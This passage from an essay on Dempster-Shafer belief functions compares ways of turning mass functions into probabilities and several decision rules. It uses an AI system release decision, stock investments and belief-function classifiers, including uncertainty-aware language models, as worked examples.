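For a single choice on a fixed betting frame, the pignistic transformation loses nothing that affects the decision. Expected utility depends on the belief function only through BetP, so two belief functions with the same BetP give the same ranking of any set of acts, whatever the stakes.

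Smets replies that the probability does not represent the agent's beliefs and is "only the function needed to derive the best decision". The belief function remains unchanged, and the agent returns to it when new evidence arrives. The warning and the audit support his reply, because after either one, an assessor who has kept the belief function can act differently on the measured risk and the release example.

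The reply is much weaker for an irreversible decision. If release is final, no later choice will use the stored belief function, and the assessor's ignorance has had the same effect as a measured risk of 2 per cent. The reply is narrower still if the agent plans ahead to avoid a sure loss, because the belief function then matters only for news the agent did not foresee.

Smets also assumes that the person who holds the beliefs makes the choice. In an organisation, the assessor may keep the masses while the board receives only "2 per cent". For the board, the reduction is then permanent unless the assessor also reports the interval.

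The model is also in tension with one of its central principles, Smets's principle of minimal commitment, under which the agent should never give a set more support than the evidence justifies. In the release example, the evidence gives catastrophe no support, yet the agent must bet as if its probability were 0.02. Smets can consistently reply that a betting share is not support. But then the caution he demands in forming beliefs places no limit on how the agent divides belief among single outcomes when choosing.

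### Classifiers that keep both levels

Some recent machine-learning systems work much as Smets recommends. They choose an answer by its betting probability and keep the belief function as a measure of uncertainty.

Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2025), in *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems*, studied a classifier that learns if-then rules. Each rule matches a new case to some degree between 0 and 1. A rule that matches to degree 0.7 divides a mass of 0.7 among the classes and puts the other 0.3 on the whole frame, which the researchers label "I don't know". Dempster's rule combines the masses from all the matching rules, and the classifier picks the class with the highest BetP.

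They compared this method with two others that used the same learned rules, one in which the rules vote and one in which the single best rule decides, and with UCS, an older system without partial matching. They did 30 runs on each of 30 datasets, holding back a tenth of the data for testing each time. They ranked the methods on each dataset by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. A lower average rank is better.

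| Method | Average rank after 10 training passes | Average rank after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief functions with BetP | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Voting | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| Single best rule | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| UCS | 3.20 | 2.50 |

After 10 passes, the belief-function method was significantly better than all the others. After 50, its lead over voting was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.074), and neither was its lead over UCS. It took 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the other two rule-based methods. Two standard methods, random forests and XGBoost, did better than it on many datasets.

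These results are not evidence for or against equal division. The masses lie only on single classes and on the whole frame, so equal division adds the same amount to every class and cannot change which one ranks first. Choosing the class with the highest belief would give identical predictions, so the gain must come from how Dempster's rule combines the evidence.

The "I don't know" mass contains information that the betting probabilities omit. In an artificial dataset of 25 points, Shiraishi and colleagues found that this mass was large in regions with no training data. Where the two classes overlapped, it was close to 0 and each class had a mass of about one half. A betting probability near one half could come from either kind of region. On real data the mass is harder to interpret. After 50 passes it was significantly larger for unseen cases than for training cases on seven of the 30 datasets,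 and never significantly smaller. But on a dataset about smokers it averaged above 0.99 throughout, even though the classifier reached a macro F1 of about 95 per cent on unseen cases. So the mass there was not a good guide to when the classifier would be wrong.

Manchingal and colleagues built a neural network that outputs a degree of belief for sets of classes as well as for single classes. A hundred classes have about 10³⁰ subsets, so the network uses only a limited number of sets, made up of classes whose examples overlap most. During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the right class and 0 if it does not. The network's prediction is the BetP computed from its outputs. In two individual examples of handwritten digits altered to deceive a classifier, an ordinary network gave wrong answers with 99.01 and 96.74 per cent confidence, while theirs showed 32.59 and 48.25 per cent.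 The researchers also report better accuracy and better detection of unfamiliar images than Bayesian networks and ensembles on several benchmarks.

Two measures of uncertainty are the entropy of BetP, which is highest when the betting probabilities are equal, and the width of the interval between belief and plausibility. Entropy can be useful for spotting unfamiliar images, but it depends only on the reduced probabilities, so it can't distinguish ignorance from risk as the width does. Entropy is 0.14 bits for both the release example and the measured risk, whereas the width is 0.04 for the release example and 0 for the measured risk.

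*Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models, and *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that answer medical questions with four options. In the worked example in *XU-RS*, a model puts 0.1 on B, 0.1 on C and 0.8 on the set {B, C}. Both answers have a betting probability of 0.5 and a width of 0.8. If a model had learned from ample data that each answer is right half the time, the betting probabilities would be the same but the width would be 0.

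The study adapted two language models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, using 10,178 training questions, then tested which words in a question affect the width. On 100 test questions per model, blanking out the words the method ranked highest changed the width more than blanking out random words. The width therefore responds to particular parts of the question, but this does not show that it measures ignorance.

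There are two reasons to doubt that the width of the interval is a good measure of the model's ignorance. First, the model's raw outputs do not always form a valid belief function, so the software rescales them. Suppose it starts with 0.6 on {B, C} and 0.6 on {A}, which rescale to 0.5 each. If the raw value on {A} rises to 0.9, the width for C falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the model is no better at telling B from C. Second, the main part of the training loss depends only on the betting probability (BetP) of the correct answer, so it is the same for all belief functions with the same BetP. A smaller part, with a weight of 0.1, pushes the output for each set towards the frequency with which that set contains the right answer, and these frequencies form an ordinary probability, which has no width. No part of the loss favours wide intervals where data are scarce, so only experiments can show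 whether the width measures ignorance well.

If the width proves reliable, a hospital might send every question with a width above 0.5 to a doctor and accept the model's answer to the rest. It would then treat two questions with the same betting probabilities differently if only one had a width above 0.5. Smets's model can justify this if the doctor is more likely to settle the wide cases, as the audit could settle the release example. If the doctor is equally good at both kinds of case, BetP gives no reason to treat them differently.

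## Would another way of computing a single probability do better?

Researchers have published about a dozen other ways to turn a mass function into a probability distribution. Those described below leave an ordinary probability unchanged, so they all give the measured risk as 0.02. They treat ignorance mass differently, so in the release example their probabilities of catastrophe range from 0 to 0.038.

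### Normalising the plausibilities

The plausibility transformation makes each outcome's probability proportional to its plausibility:

PlP(ω) = Pl({ω}) / Σ Pl({ω′}), summing over all outcomes ω′

In the release example, the plausibilities are 1 for "no catastrophe" and 0.04 for "catastrophe". Dividing each by their sum gives catastrophe a probability of 0.04/1.04, or 0.038, nearly twice its betting probability.

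The main advantage of this conversion is that it commutes with Dempster's rule, so combining before or after converting gives the same answer. An outcome lies in the intersection of two sets exactly when it lies in both, so its combined plausibility before rescaling is the product of its two separate plausibilities. If a second evaluation again finds "no catastrophe" with a reliability of 0.9, combining first gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.004/1.004, or 0.0040. Converting first gives probabilities of 0.038 and 0.091 for catastrophe, and combining these by multiplying and rescaling also gives 0.0040. Equal division gave 0.0020 when combining first and 0.0011 when converting first.

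Frans Voorbraak proposed the conversion in 1989. According to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), he wanted to reduce the amount of computation that belief functions require. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) points out that combining two converted belief functions only requires multiplying their probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results.

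In *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, Cobb and Shenoy (2003) wanted to translate belief-function models into equivalent Bayesian ones, so that people could mix the two kinds of model and summarise complicated results as well as make decisions by expected utility. They argued that the pignistic transformation is the wrong tool for this because it conflicts with Dempster's rule.

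Daniel (2005), in *On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions*, proved that no other conversion commutes with Dempster's rule and leaves ordinary probabilities unchanged. Let T be such a conversion, U the uniform distribution and ⊕ Dempster's rule. Combining a probability with U does not change it, so

T(m) = T(m) ⊕ U = T(m) ⊕ T(U) = T(m ⊕ U) = m ⊕ U

The last step holds because m ⊕ U is already a probability. Combining m with U multiplies every outcome's plausibility by the same number and rescales, which gives the plausibility transformation of m.

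The proof also shows that the conversion gives the probability a Bayesian would reach by assuming even odds at the start and treating the plausibilities as the strength of the evidence. In the release example, this Bayesian trusts the evaluation at 0.96 before seeing its result and expects a worthless evaluation to report "no catastrophe" every time. A sound evaluation would have reported a catastrophe half the time, so a report of "no catastrophe" raises the probability that the evaluation is worthless from 0.04 to 0.04/0.52, or 0.077. A worthless evaluation leaves the odds even, so the probability of catastrophe is half of that, or 0.038. Equal division gives 0.02 because it treats the 0.04 as the doubt that remains after the result is known.

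*Plato's Cave in the Dempster-Shafer land* similarly applies the plausibility transformation to a change in belief and the pignistic transformation to a state of belief. An assessor who cannot say when they formed their 4 per cent doubt has no basis for choosing between the two numbers.

The even starting odds do not matter if the assessor has a better starting probability to replace them. *The intersection probability* (2022) reports Voorbraak's result that the converted distribution gives the same answer as the belief function when either is combined with an ordinary probability. Suppose that past experience with similar systems suggests a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Combining this with either the original masses or the 0.038 gives 0.00004. Combining it with the betting probability of 0.02 gives about half that.

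### Where the plausibility transformation goes wrong

In the murder of Mr Jones, the masses were 1/2 on {Mary} and 1/2 on {Peter, Paul}. Each suspect has a plausibility of 1/2, so the plausibility transformation gives each a probability of 1/3. But the investigator knows that a fair coin gave Mary a probability of 1/2. An investigator who sells a ticket for 1/3 that pays 1 if Mary is the killer therefore loses 1/6 on average.

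The investigator at least avoids the sure loss that comes from updating, because the calculation is the same as Zhou and Feng's with a uniform prior and masses that represent only the evidence.

Cobb and Shenoy reject the demand that a probability lie between belief and plausibility. They say it comes from taking the two numbers as bounds on an unknown probability, a reading that does not fit Dempster's rule. This defence is reasonable where no chance process lies behind the evidence, but it does not help with Mary, whose chance of 1/2 is known however the numbers are interpreted. Daniel's result also rules out a conversion that both commutes with Dempster's rule and always stays between belief and plausibility.

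The plausibility transformation also depends on how the outcomes are listed, sometimes more than equal division does. With nine harmless outcomes and one catastrophe, it gives catastrophe a probability of 0.04/9.04, or 0.0044. With one harmless outcome and three kinds of catastrophe, it gives 0.12/1.12, or 0.107, and the safety engineer who lists thirty kinds would get 0.55. The plausibility of a catastrophe of any kind is only 0.04, and equal division can never give a probability higher than that.

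Denœux considers the plausibility transformation suitable for approximating a belief-function model by a probabilistic one, but knows of no argument for using it to make decisions. Cobb and Shenoy recommend it for decisions, but they argue from how evidence combines. The closest thing to a decision argument is the Bayesian reading, which is persuasive only to someone who accepts the even starting odds.

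### Sharing mass in proportion to the evidence

A second family of conversions divides each set's mass unequally, giving more to the outcomes that already have more support. Sudano (2015), in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, a paper first presented in 2001, defined four of them:

- PrBl divides the mass of each set among its members in proportion to their beliefs.
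- PrPl divides it in proportion to their plausibilities.
- PraPl starts from each outcome's belief and adds the same fraction of its plausibility, with the fraction chosen so that the total is 1.
- PrScP divides each mass in proportion to the final probabilities themselves, which a computer finds by repeated approximation.

Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache later proposed DSmP, which uses beliefs but adds a small constant ε to each outcome:

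DSmP(ω) = m({ω}) + Σ m(A) × (m({ω}) + ε) / (Σ m({ω′}) + ε|A|)

The outer sum covers all sets A that contain ω and have at least two members, and the inner sum covers the members ω′ of A. When ε is zero, the formula is PrBl. As ε grows, the shares become more equal.

The table compares the conversions on the release example. Its last column gives the probabilistic information content (PIC), which measures how decisive a distribution is on a scale from 0 to 1.

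| Conversion | Catastrophe, one harmless outcome | Catastrophe, nine harmless outcomes | Expected utility of release, one harmless outcome | PIC, one harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility transformation | 0.038 | 0.0044 | −2.88 | 0.765 |
| BetP | 0.020 | 0.0040 | −1.02 | 0.859 |
| PraPl | 0.0015 | 0.0044 | 0.84 | 0.983 |
| PrPl | 0.0015 | 0.0002 | 0.84 | 0.983 |
| DSmP, ε = 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.0040 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
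| PrBl, or DSmP with ε = 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

PrScP also gives catastrophe a probability of 0 on the list of two outcomes. PrBl is undefined on the longer list because it divides mass in proportion to the belief in each single outcome, and those beliefs are all 0.

PrBl gives catastrophe a probability of 0 because no evidence directly supports it. This rule is dangerous for rare harms because it treats a lack of direct evidence as proof that they cannot happen. Such evidence is usually missing because the harms have not yet happened and most testing looks for signs of safety.

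PrBl would still put the risk at 0 if the evaluation had a reliability of 0.5, or even 0.01. An assessor who used it would hold back the system with a measured risk of 2 per cent and release the one whose evaluation might be worthless, however large the possible loss. A company could make a system look safer by not collecting data that would reveal a small risk.

Bayes' rule also cannot raise a probability of 0. If the assessor keeps only the converted probabilities, the probability stays at 0 after the outside tester's warning. If the assessor keeps the masses, combines them with the warning and converts again, PrBl rises from 0 to 0.04.

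Dezert and Smarandache (2009), in *An introduction to DSmT*, recognised part of the problem. In their example, A has a mass of 0.4, B has none and {A, B} has 0.6. Equal division gives B 0.3, and DSmP with ε = 0 gives it nothing. They say that B should receive some of the shared mass and that ε must be positive in such cases, and they prefer the result for ε = 0.001, which gives B 0.0015. But B's plausibility is 0.6, and the evidence does not determine ε. In the release example, the assessor would hold the system back only if ε exceeded 0.47.

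DSmP also behaves oddly when the list of outcomes gets longer. Splitting "no catastrophe" into nine kinds means the 0.96 belongs to a set of outcomes instead of a single one. The constant then divides the ignorance mass equally among all ten outcomes, so the probability of catastrophe rises about a hundredfold, from 0.00004 to 0.004.

PrPl and PraPl avoid a probability of 0, but they count the low plausibility of catastrophe twice. In PrPl, the 0.04 first limits the mass to be shared and then reduces catastrophe's portion to 0.04/1.04. PraPl can also exceed the limit its inventor claims for it. In Daniel's counterexample, a, b and c each have a mass of 0.1 and {a, b} has 0.7. Only {c} can add to the probability of c, so it should be exactly 0.1, but PraPl gives 0.141.

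Sudano designed his conversions for systems that compare probabilities with a fixed threshold, because the decision is simpler when most possibilities fall below the threshold. His example is an aircraft that may be friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The evidence gives "hostile" a belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.26. A human operator sees every label with a probability above 0.0455.

| Conversion | Friendly | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile | Labels shown |
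|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetP | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 4 |
| PrPl | 0.454 | 0.361 | 0.118 | 0.067 | 4 |
| PrBl | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 3 |
| PrScP | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 2 |

PrScP removes "hostile" from the operator's screen without any new evidence about the aircraft. As a safeguard, Sudano suggests using PrScP only when the beliefs in single outcomes have a high total and their plausibilities a low one, and using BetP when the evidence is thin. But in the release example these totals are 0.96 and 1.04, and both would be 1 for an ordinary probability. With most thresholds, Sudano's rule would therefore lead to PrScP, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.

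### Ranking conversions by entropy

Much of the literature ranks conversions by PIC, which Sudano introduced:

PIC(P) = 1 + Σ P(ω) log P(ω) / log n

Here n is the number of outcomes. PIC is 1 minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy to its largest possible value. It is 0 when all outcomes are equally probable and 1 when one of them is certain. Sudano describes a PIC of 1 as total knowledge to make a correct decision. *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* uses PIC to sort the conversions it compares.

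PIC measures how confident the converted distribution is, but the evidence is the same whichever conversion the assessor chooses. Any extra confidence must come from how the conversion divides the mass that the evidence left undivided. The easiest way to raise PIC is to give all of that mass to the favourite, as if there were no ignorance. In the release example, the higher a conversion's PIC, the lower the probability it gives to catastrophe. PIC would be a reasonable measure of progress if new evidence had raised it.

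In *Is Entropy Enough to Evaluate the Probability Transformation Approach of Belief Function?*, Han, Dezert and colleagues (2010) tested the criterion with a conversion that searches all the probabilities between belief and plausibility for the one with the lowest entropy. They compared it with the existing conversions on numerical examples. On the masses from Sudano's aircraft example, BetP has a PIC of 0.093, PrBl 0.310, PrScP 0.325 and the new conversion 0.481, so the new conversion is the best by the usual criterion. Its PIC is this high because it raises the probability of "friendly" to 0.73, the highest value its plausibility allows.

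A two-outcome example shows why Han and colleagues rejected their own conversion. With masses of 0.3 on the first outcome, 0.1 on the second and 0.6 on both together, equal division gives 0.6 and 0.4, while the new conversion gives 0.9 and 0.1. They changed the masses to 0.1000001, 0.1 and 0.7999999. The evidence now barely distinguishes the outcomes, but the conversion still gives 0.9 to the first. They called decisions based on it "too risky" and concluded that PIC alone is not enough to judge a conversion. Their criticism is more convincing because Dezert's own DSmP scores well on PIC.

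*Evaluation of probability transformations of belief functions* (2016) combines PIC with the distance between the original masses and the converted probabilities. It also proposes judging conversions by how well they perform in pattern classification. *Belief Evolution Network-based Probability Transformation and Fusion* (2021) scores conversions on both PIC and closeness to the original masses too, and finds that its new conversion does best on its example.

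A distance penalty discourages the most extreme answers, but half of such a score still rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Neither half measures whether outcomes with a probability of 0.02 happen about 2 per cent of the time. Classification tests come closer because the right answers are known, but sorting common classes well is weak evidence that a method gives good probabilities for a harm that has never occurred.

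### Sets of outcomes and overlapping outcomes

For a bet on a set of outcomes, the pignistic formula multiplies each focal set's mass by the fraction of its members that are in the set being bet on. *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation*, by Dezert, Smarandache and Daniel, handles outcomes that can occur together by counting parts of a Venn diagram instead, as with the engineer's two components earlier. If three outcomes can all overlap, the diagram has seven parts and each outcome covers four, so under total ignorance each has a probability of 4/7. If no outcomes overlap, the formula reduces to BetP. Suppose the release example lists a cyberattack and a loss of control, which could happen together. The frame then has one harmless part and three catastrophic ones, and catastrophe gets 0.03, compared with 0.027 if the two could not happen together. DSmP can use the same count of parts.

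### Which conversion for which task?

Shahpari and Seyedin (2015), in *A Study on Properties of Dempster-Shafer Theory to Probability Theory Transformations*, checked nine conversions against five conditions that Cobb and Shenoy had proposed. None of the nine gave consistent answers when the assessor dropped a question that no longer mattered. In the power-plant example, circuit state C1 gets 1/3 if the guard converts his beliefs about both circuits together, and 1/2 if he drops circuit D first. Both BetP and the plausibility transformation behave this way. They propose modified versions of the two that pass the test.

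Daniel concludes that no conversion is best in general and recommends choosing by task. For bets, he recommends BetP but warns against combining betting probabilities by Dempster's rule. For probabilities that will be combined with further evidence, or for finding the most plausible outcome, he recommends the plausibility transformation.

He suggests finding the outcome with the most direct support by making probabilities proportional to belief, or by using a stepwise version that passes mass from each set down to slightly smaller ones. The stepwise version is defined even on the list with nine harmless outcomes. There it passes all the ignorance mass to the set of harmless outcomes, so catastrophe again gets probability 0.

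A release decision is a bet in Daniel's sense, so his advice leads back to 0.02.

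## Which decision rules use the whole belief function?

An assessor does not have to compute a probability first. Several rules value each act directly from the masses. They differ mainly in how they value a focal set whose members have different utilities, since the evidence gives no weights for the members. Two of them assume the worst or the best:

Lower expected utility = Σ m(A) × (lowest utility in A)

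Upper expected utility = Σ m(A) × (highest utility in A)

As Denœux explains, these are also the lowest and highest expected utilities that the act has under any probability between belief and plausibility.

In the release example, suppose a catastrophe is worth −99 instead of −100, which keeps the sums round. A safe release is still worth 1, and holding the system back is still worth 0.

Lower expected utility of release = 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−99) = −3

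Upper expected utility of release = 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 1

An assessor who goes by the lower value holds the system back, and one who goes by the upper value releases it. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist, mixes the two. It gives weight a, the pessimism index, to the lower value and 1 − a to the upper one:

Value of release = a × (−3) + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 − 4a

The assessor releases the system only if the index a is below 0.25. Thomas Strat interpreted the index as the agent's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. In the release example, that is q, the chance of a catastrophe if the evaluation is worthless.

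| Rule | Value of release, release example | Value of release, measured risk of 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected utility | −3 | −1.0 |
| Upper expected utility | 1 | −1.0 |
| Hurwicz rule | 1 − 4a | −1.0 |
| BetP, two outcomes | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| BetP, ten outcomes (nine harmless) | 0.60 | −1.0 |

The index has no effect on the measured risk because that risk involves no ignorance. An assessor with an index above 0.5 would rather face the measured risk than the release example, much as most people prefer the red ticket in Ellsberg's urn. An index below 0.5 reverses this preference.

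Jaffray's version of the rule, which follows from his axioms, also gives a way to find someone's index. The person compares "you will get one of these two consequences, and nothing more is known" with a lottery that gives the worse consequence with a known probability. Their index is the probability at which they are indifferent. The Hurwicz rule uses the same index everywhere, but Jaffray allowed it to vary with the consequences, so someone can be more pessimistic about a catastrophe than about losing a small bet.

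Ma and colleagues propose computing the index from the evidence, so that the agent is more cautious when there is more ignorance. The index is Σ m(A) log |A| divided by the logarithm of the number of consequences, which comes to 0.04 for release. Release is then worth 0.84, because the rule in effect gives catastrophe a probability of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. The ignorance mass counts twice because it also sets the index, so a small mass makes the rule more optimistic about that mass. Denœux considers the proposal weakly justified.

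### A betting frame sets the pessimism index

On a list with i harmless and j catastrophic outcomes, the betting probability of catastrophe is 0.04 × j/(i + j). A catastrophe is 100 worse than a safe release, so

expected utility of release = 1 − 100 × 0.04 × j/(i + j) = 1 − 4 × j/(i + j)

This is the Hurwicz value with a = j/(i + j). The index a is 0.5 for the list of two outcomes and 0.1 for the list with nine harmless outcomes. With three harmless outcomes and one catastrophe, it is 0.25 and the assessor is indifferent. The safety engineer who listed thirty catastrophes has an index of 0.97 and the sales manager who listed thirty markets has one of 0.03, though neither may ever have thought about how pessimistic to be.

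One advantage of choosing the index openly is that people can argue about it. A board can discuss whether a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is a sensible assumption about a system whose evaluation was worthless. It would learn much less from discussing whether "a product that nobody buys" belongs on the list of outcomes.

The match is exact because release has only two possible consequences. When an act has more, equal division also counts those between the best and the worst, so a single list can correspond to a different index for each act. In the investment example from Denœux, the evidence put 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on {1, 2}, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on all three. On the list of three scenarios, equal division gives each stock the value it would have under an index of 0.58 for stock 1, 0.45 for stock 2 and 0.59 for stocks 3 and 4. Stock 2 has the lowest index, and so the most optimistic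 treatment, because its middle payoff of 49 is closer to its best (70) than to its worst (2).

### Regret

An act's regret in a state is how much less it yields than the best available act would. Under Ronald Yager's generalised minimax regret, the decision-maker finds each act's largest regret in each focal set, multiplies it by the set's mass, adds up the results and chooses the act with the smallest total.

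If the system is safe, the regret is 0 for releasing it and 1 for holding it back. In a catastrophe, the regret is 99 for releasing and 0 for holding.

Release: 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 99 = 3.96

Holding: 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 1

The rule favours holding by 2.96, the same margin as the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.99, so the assessor is almost as cautious as possible without having chosen to be.

Regret also depends on which acts are available. Suppose the investor knows nothing about the scenarios. The largest regret is 26 for stock 2 and 27 for stock 4, so the investor buys stock 2. If a new stock pays 100 in scenario 2 and nothing otherwise, these regrets become 30 and 27, and the investor buys stock 4. The new stock changes the choice even though the investor rejects it, because its own largest regret is 49. Under the investor's actual evidence, the new stock makes no difference, because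 stock 2 still has the lower total, 17.3 compared with 24.3 for stock 4.

### The same choice under every rule

In total ignorance, the rules disagree about the four stocks. Stock 1 has the best worst payoff, stock 3 the highest possible payoff, stock 2 the smallest regret and stock 4 the highest average. With the investor's evidence, they all agree:

| | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | BetP | Total regret |
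|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 40.5 |
| Stock 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 43.8 | 15.3 |
| Stock 3 | 2.8 | 49.7 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| Stock 4 | 22.3 | 49.3 | 33.4 | 24.3 |

Stock 2 has both the highest lower value and the highest upper value, so the Hurwicz rule chooses it for any value of its index. Its betting expectation is also 12 points higher than stock 1's. Even so, the evidence does not quite settle the choice.

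### Rules that can leave several acts in play

All the rules so far rank every act. Others compare two acts only when the evidence is strong enough and leave the rest unranked.

Interval dominance discards an act only if some other act has a lower value at least as high as the first act's upper value. No stock in the table meets this condition, so all four stay. The rule discards too few acts to be of much use. The example has a fifth stock, which pays 35, 20 and 23 in the three scenarios. Stock 1 pays 37, 25 and 23, so nobody has a reason to buy the fifth stock. Interval dominance still keeps the fifth stock, because its upper value is 33.8 and no other stock has a lower value that high.

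Peter Walley's maximality rule compares acts state by state. An act stays in play unless another has a positive lower expected gain over it. Stock 2 pays 12 more than stock 1 in scenario 1, 45 more in scenario 2 and 21 less in scenario 3. Its lower expected gain over stock 1 is therefore

0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × (−21) + 0.3 × (−21) = −1.2

Stock 1 remains an option. Stocks 3 and 4 are ruled out because the lower gains of stock 2 over them are 5.1 and 0.4. Stock 5 is also ruled out because the lower gain of stock 1 over it is 1.2.

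Stock 1 is better than stock 2 when the probability of scenario 3 exceeds that of scenario 2 by more than 4/11, or about 0.36. The evidence allows scenario 3 a probability of at most 0.4, so this happens only if nearly all of the ignorance mass goes to scenario 3. With probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, stock 1 is worth 31.4 and stock 2 is worth 30.2. The lower values in the table don't show that stock 1 can be better because they are calculated from different probabilities. The mass on {1, 2} is assigned to scenario 2 for stock 1's lower value and to scenario 1 for stock 2's.

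Stock 2 is still the sensible purchase, and using BetP does the investor no harm here. But the betting expectations do not show that the evidence leaves other choices open. They also misleadingly rank stock 4 above stock 1, although the evidence rules out stock 4 but not stock 1.

A stricter rule, e-admissibility, keeps an act only if it is best under at least one candidate probability. Suppose an agent who knows nothing about an event A can choose between 0.4 in cash, a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Maximality keeps the cash because neither ticket has a higher expected value under every candidate probability. E-admissibility discards it because, whatever the probability of A, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 0.5. Stocks 1 and 2 are both e-admissible.

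In the release example, holding pays 0 in every state, so these rules all reduce to the same comparison. The lower expected gain is −3 for release over holding and −1 for holding over release. Neither is positive, so the rules discard neither act. For the measured risk, the expected gain of holding over release is exactly 1, so every rule discards release.

### Utilities with two ends

Denœux and Shenoy (2020), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, start from axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern but do not require the agent to rank every pair of acts. They use Dempster's rule to reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single lottery. The arguments of Jaffray and Smets do not use that rule, so it is less clear that they apply to belief functions that represent evidence.

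In this theory, the agent compares each focal set with a reference lottery between the best and the worst outcome, and the lottery may itself involve some ignorance. In one example, an agent knows only that a gamble pays either $100 or nothing. She prefers the gamble to a known chance of winning $100 if that chance is at most 0.2, and prefers the known chance if it is at least 0.3. She cannot rank the two if the chance is in between, so the gamble's utility is the interval [0.2, 0.3] on a scale from 0 to 1. She prefers one act to another only if both ends of its utility interval are at least as high as the corresponding ends of the other's.

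Her pessimism index is between 0.7 and 0.8. With the same index in the release example, she would value release at between −2.2 and −1.8 and would hold the system back. An assessor with an index between 0.2 and 0.3 would value release at between −0.2 and 0.2 and would have no preference. An index range of 0 to 1 gives the full interval from −3 to 1, and a single index gives the Hurwicz value. The theory lets people be unsure of their own attitude to ignorance without having to consider every possible attitude.

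Denœux and Shenoy also discuss informal experiments on how people actually choose. An urn holds balls of up to six colours, and exactly one ball is red. You name a colour and win $100 if a ball drawn at random has that colour. Every respondent named red when the urn had seven balls or fewer, and several switched to another colour when it had eight or more. With seven balls, red has a chance of 1/7, or 0.14, and equal division gives every other colour 6/35, or 0.17, so an agent using BetP would not have named red. If a single index describes these respondents, it was at least 0.83. The respondents could not answer that they were undecided, so the experiments do not test whether people have intervals.

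### Goals instead of utilities

Shafer questioned whether people have utilities at all. He wrote his alternative, *Constructive decision theory*, in 1982 and published it in 2016. To put a utility on buying a car, you must first judge how likely you are to keep your driving licence and your health. The utility therefore contains probabilities about other matters, which may differ from the ones you would reach by considering those matters in detail. Shafer calls this the problem of small worlds.

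His theory uses goals, which people make by deciding what to value whatever else happens. A goal Aᵢ is a set of ways things could turn out, and it has a weight wᵢ. An act scores the expected weight of the goals it ensures minus that of the goals it precludes. As Denœux shows, this comes, apart from a constant, to

score = Σ wᵢ × [Bel(Aᵢ) + Pl(Aᵢ)], summing over all goals

where belief and plausibility depend on the act. Suppose the company has two goals, to avoid a catastrophe, with weight 99, and to run a useful system without one, with weight 1.

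Release: 99 × (0.96 + 1) + 1 × (0.96 + 1) = 196

Holding: 99 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 0) = 198

The company holds the system back. The gap of 2 is twice the size of the −1.0 that BetP gives on two outcomes, because the goals are nested. Running the system safely includes avoiding a catastrophe. With nested goals, the total weight of the goals that a focal set ensures is the set's lowest utility, and the total weight of the goals it leaves possible is its highest. The score is therefore the sum of the lower and upper expected utilities, which is twice the Hurwicz value with an index of one half.

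Unlike equal division, this result stays the same when someone splits an outcome. But the theory assumes a neutral attitude to ignorance. The measured risk also scores 196, so the score does not distinguish it from the release example.

Denœux suggests a partial version that compares ensured and precluded goals separately. Release ensures an expected weight of 96 and precludes none, while holding ensures 99 and precludes 1. Holding ensures more but also precludes more, so this version gives the company no ranking. With the measured risk, release ensures 98 and precludes 2, so holding is better on both counts.

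### What the rules cost

The Hurwicz rule and Shafer's score compress the evidence just as BetP does, because a complete ranking needs one number for each act. But the Hurwicz index is explicit and can be varied. An assessor can tell the board that release is justified only for an index below 0.25, and that no index would justify it for the measured risk. Each index also corresponds to a standard of proof. With these stakes, release needs an evaluation more than 96 per cent reliable for an index of 0.25, 98 per cent for 0.5 and 99 per cent for 1.

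A more serious problem is that the values these rules give to separate bets need not add up to the value of the bets held together. In another example that Denœux and Shenoy discuss, you win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn has the number 687. One urn holds a thousand balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. The other also holds a thousand balls, but nobody knows how many have each number. Many people chose the unknown urn, and the Hurwicz rule gives the same choice for any index below 0.999. With an index of 0.8, a ticket on the unknown urn is worth $20. The same is true for every number, so someone following the rule would pay $15 for each of a thousand tickets, one per number. They would spend $15,000 and win exactly $100.

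The agent avoids this loss by valuing the tickets as a bundle, which is worth $100 at any index. This works only if the agent sees all the offers together, and that limitation is again an argument for using a probability. Giang and Shenoy (2010), in *A Decision Theory for Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, answer a similar objection that Walley raised against belief functions with nested focal sets, such as the one in the release example. They argue that when a belief function comes from statistical evidence, nothing justifies treating plausibility as a betting price. This is a fair defense of the belief function, but it does not protect a Hurwicz agent, who pays more than the belief for a ticket whenever the index is below 1 and there is ignorance about the event.

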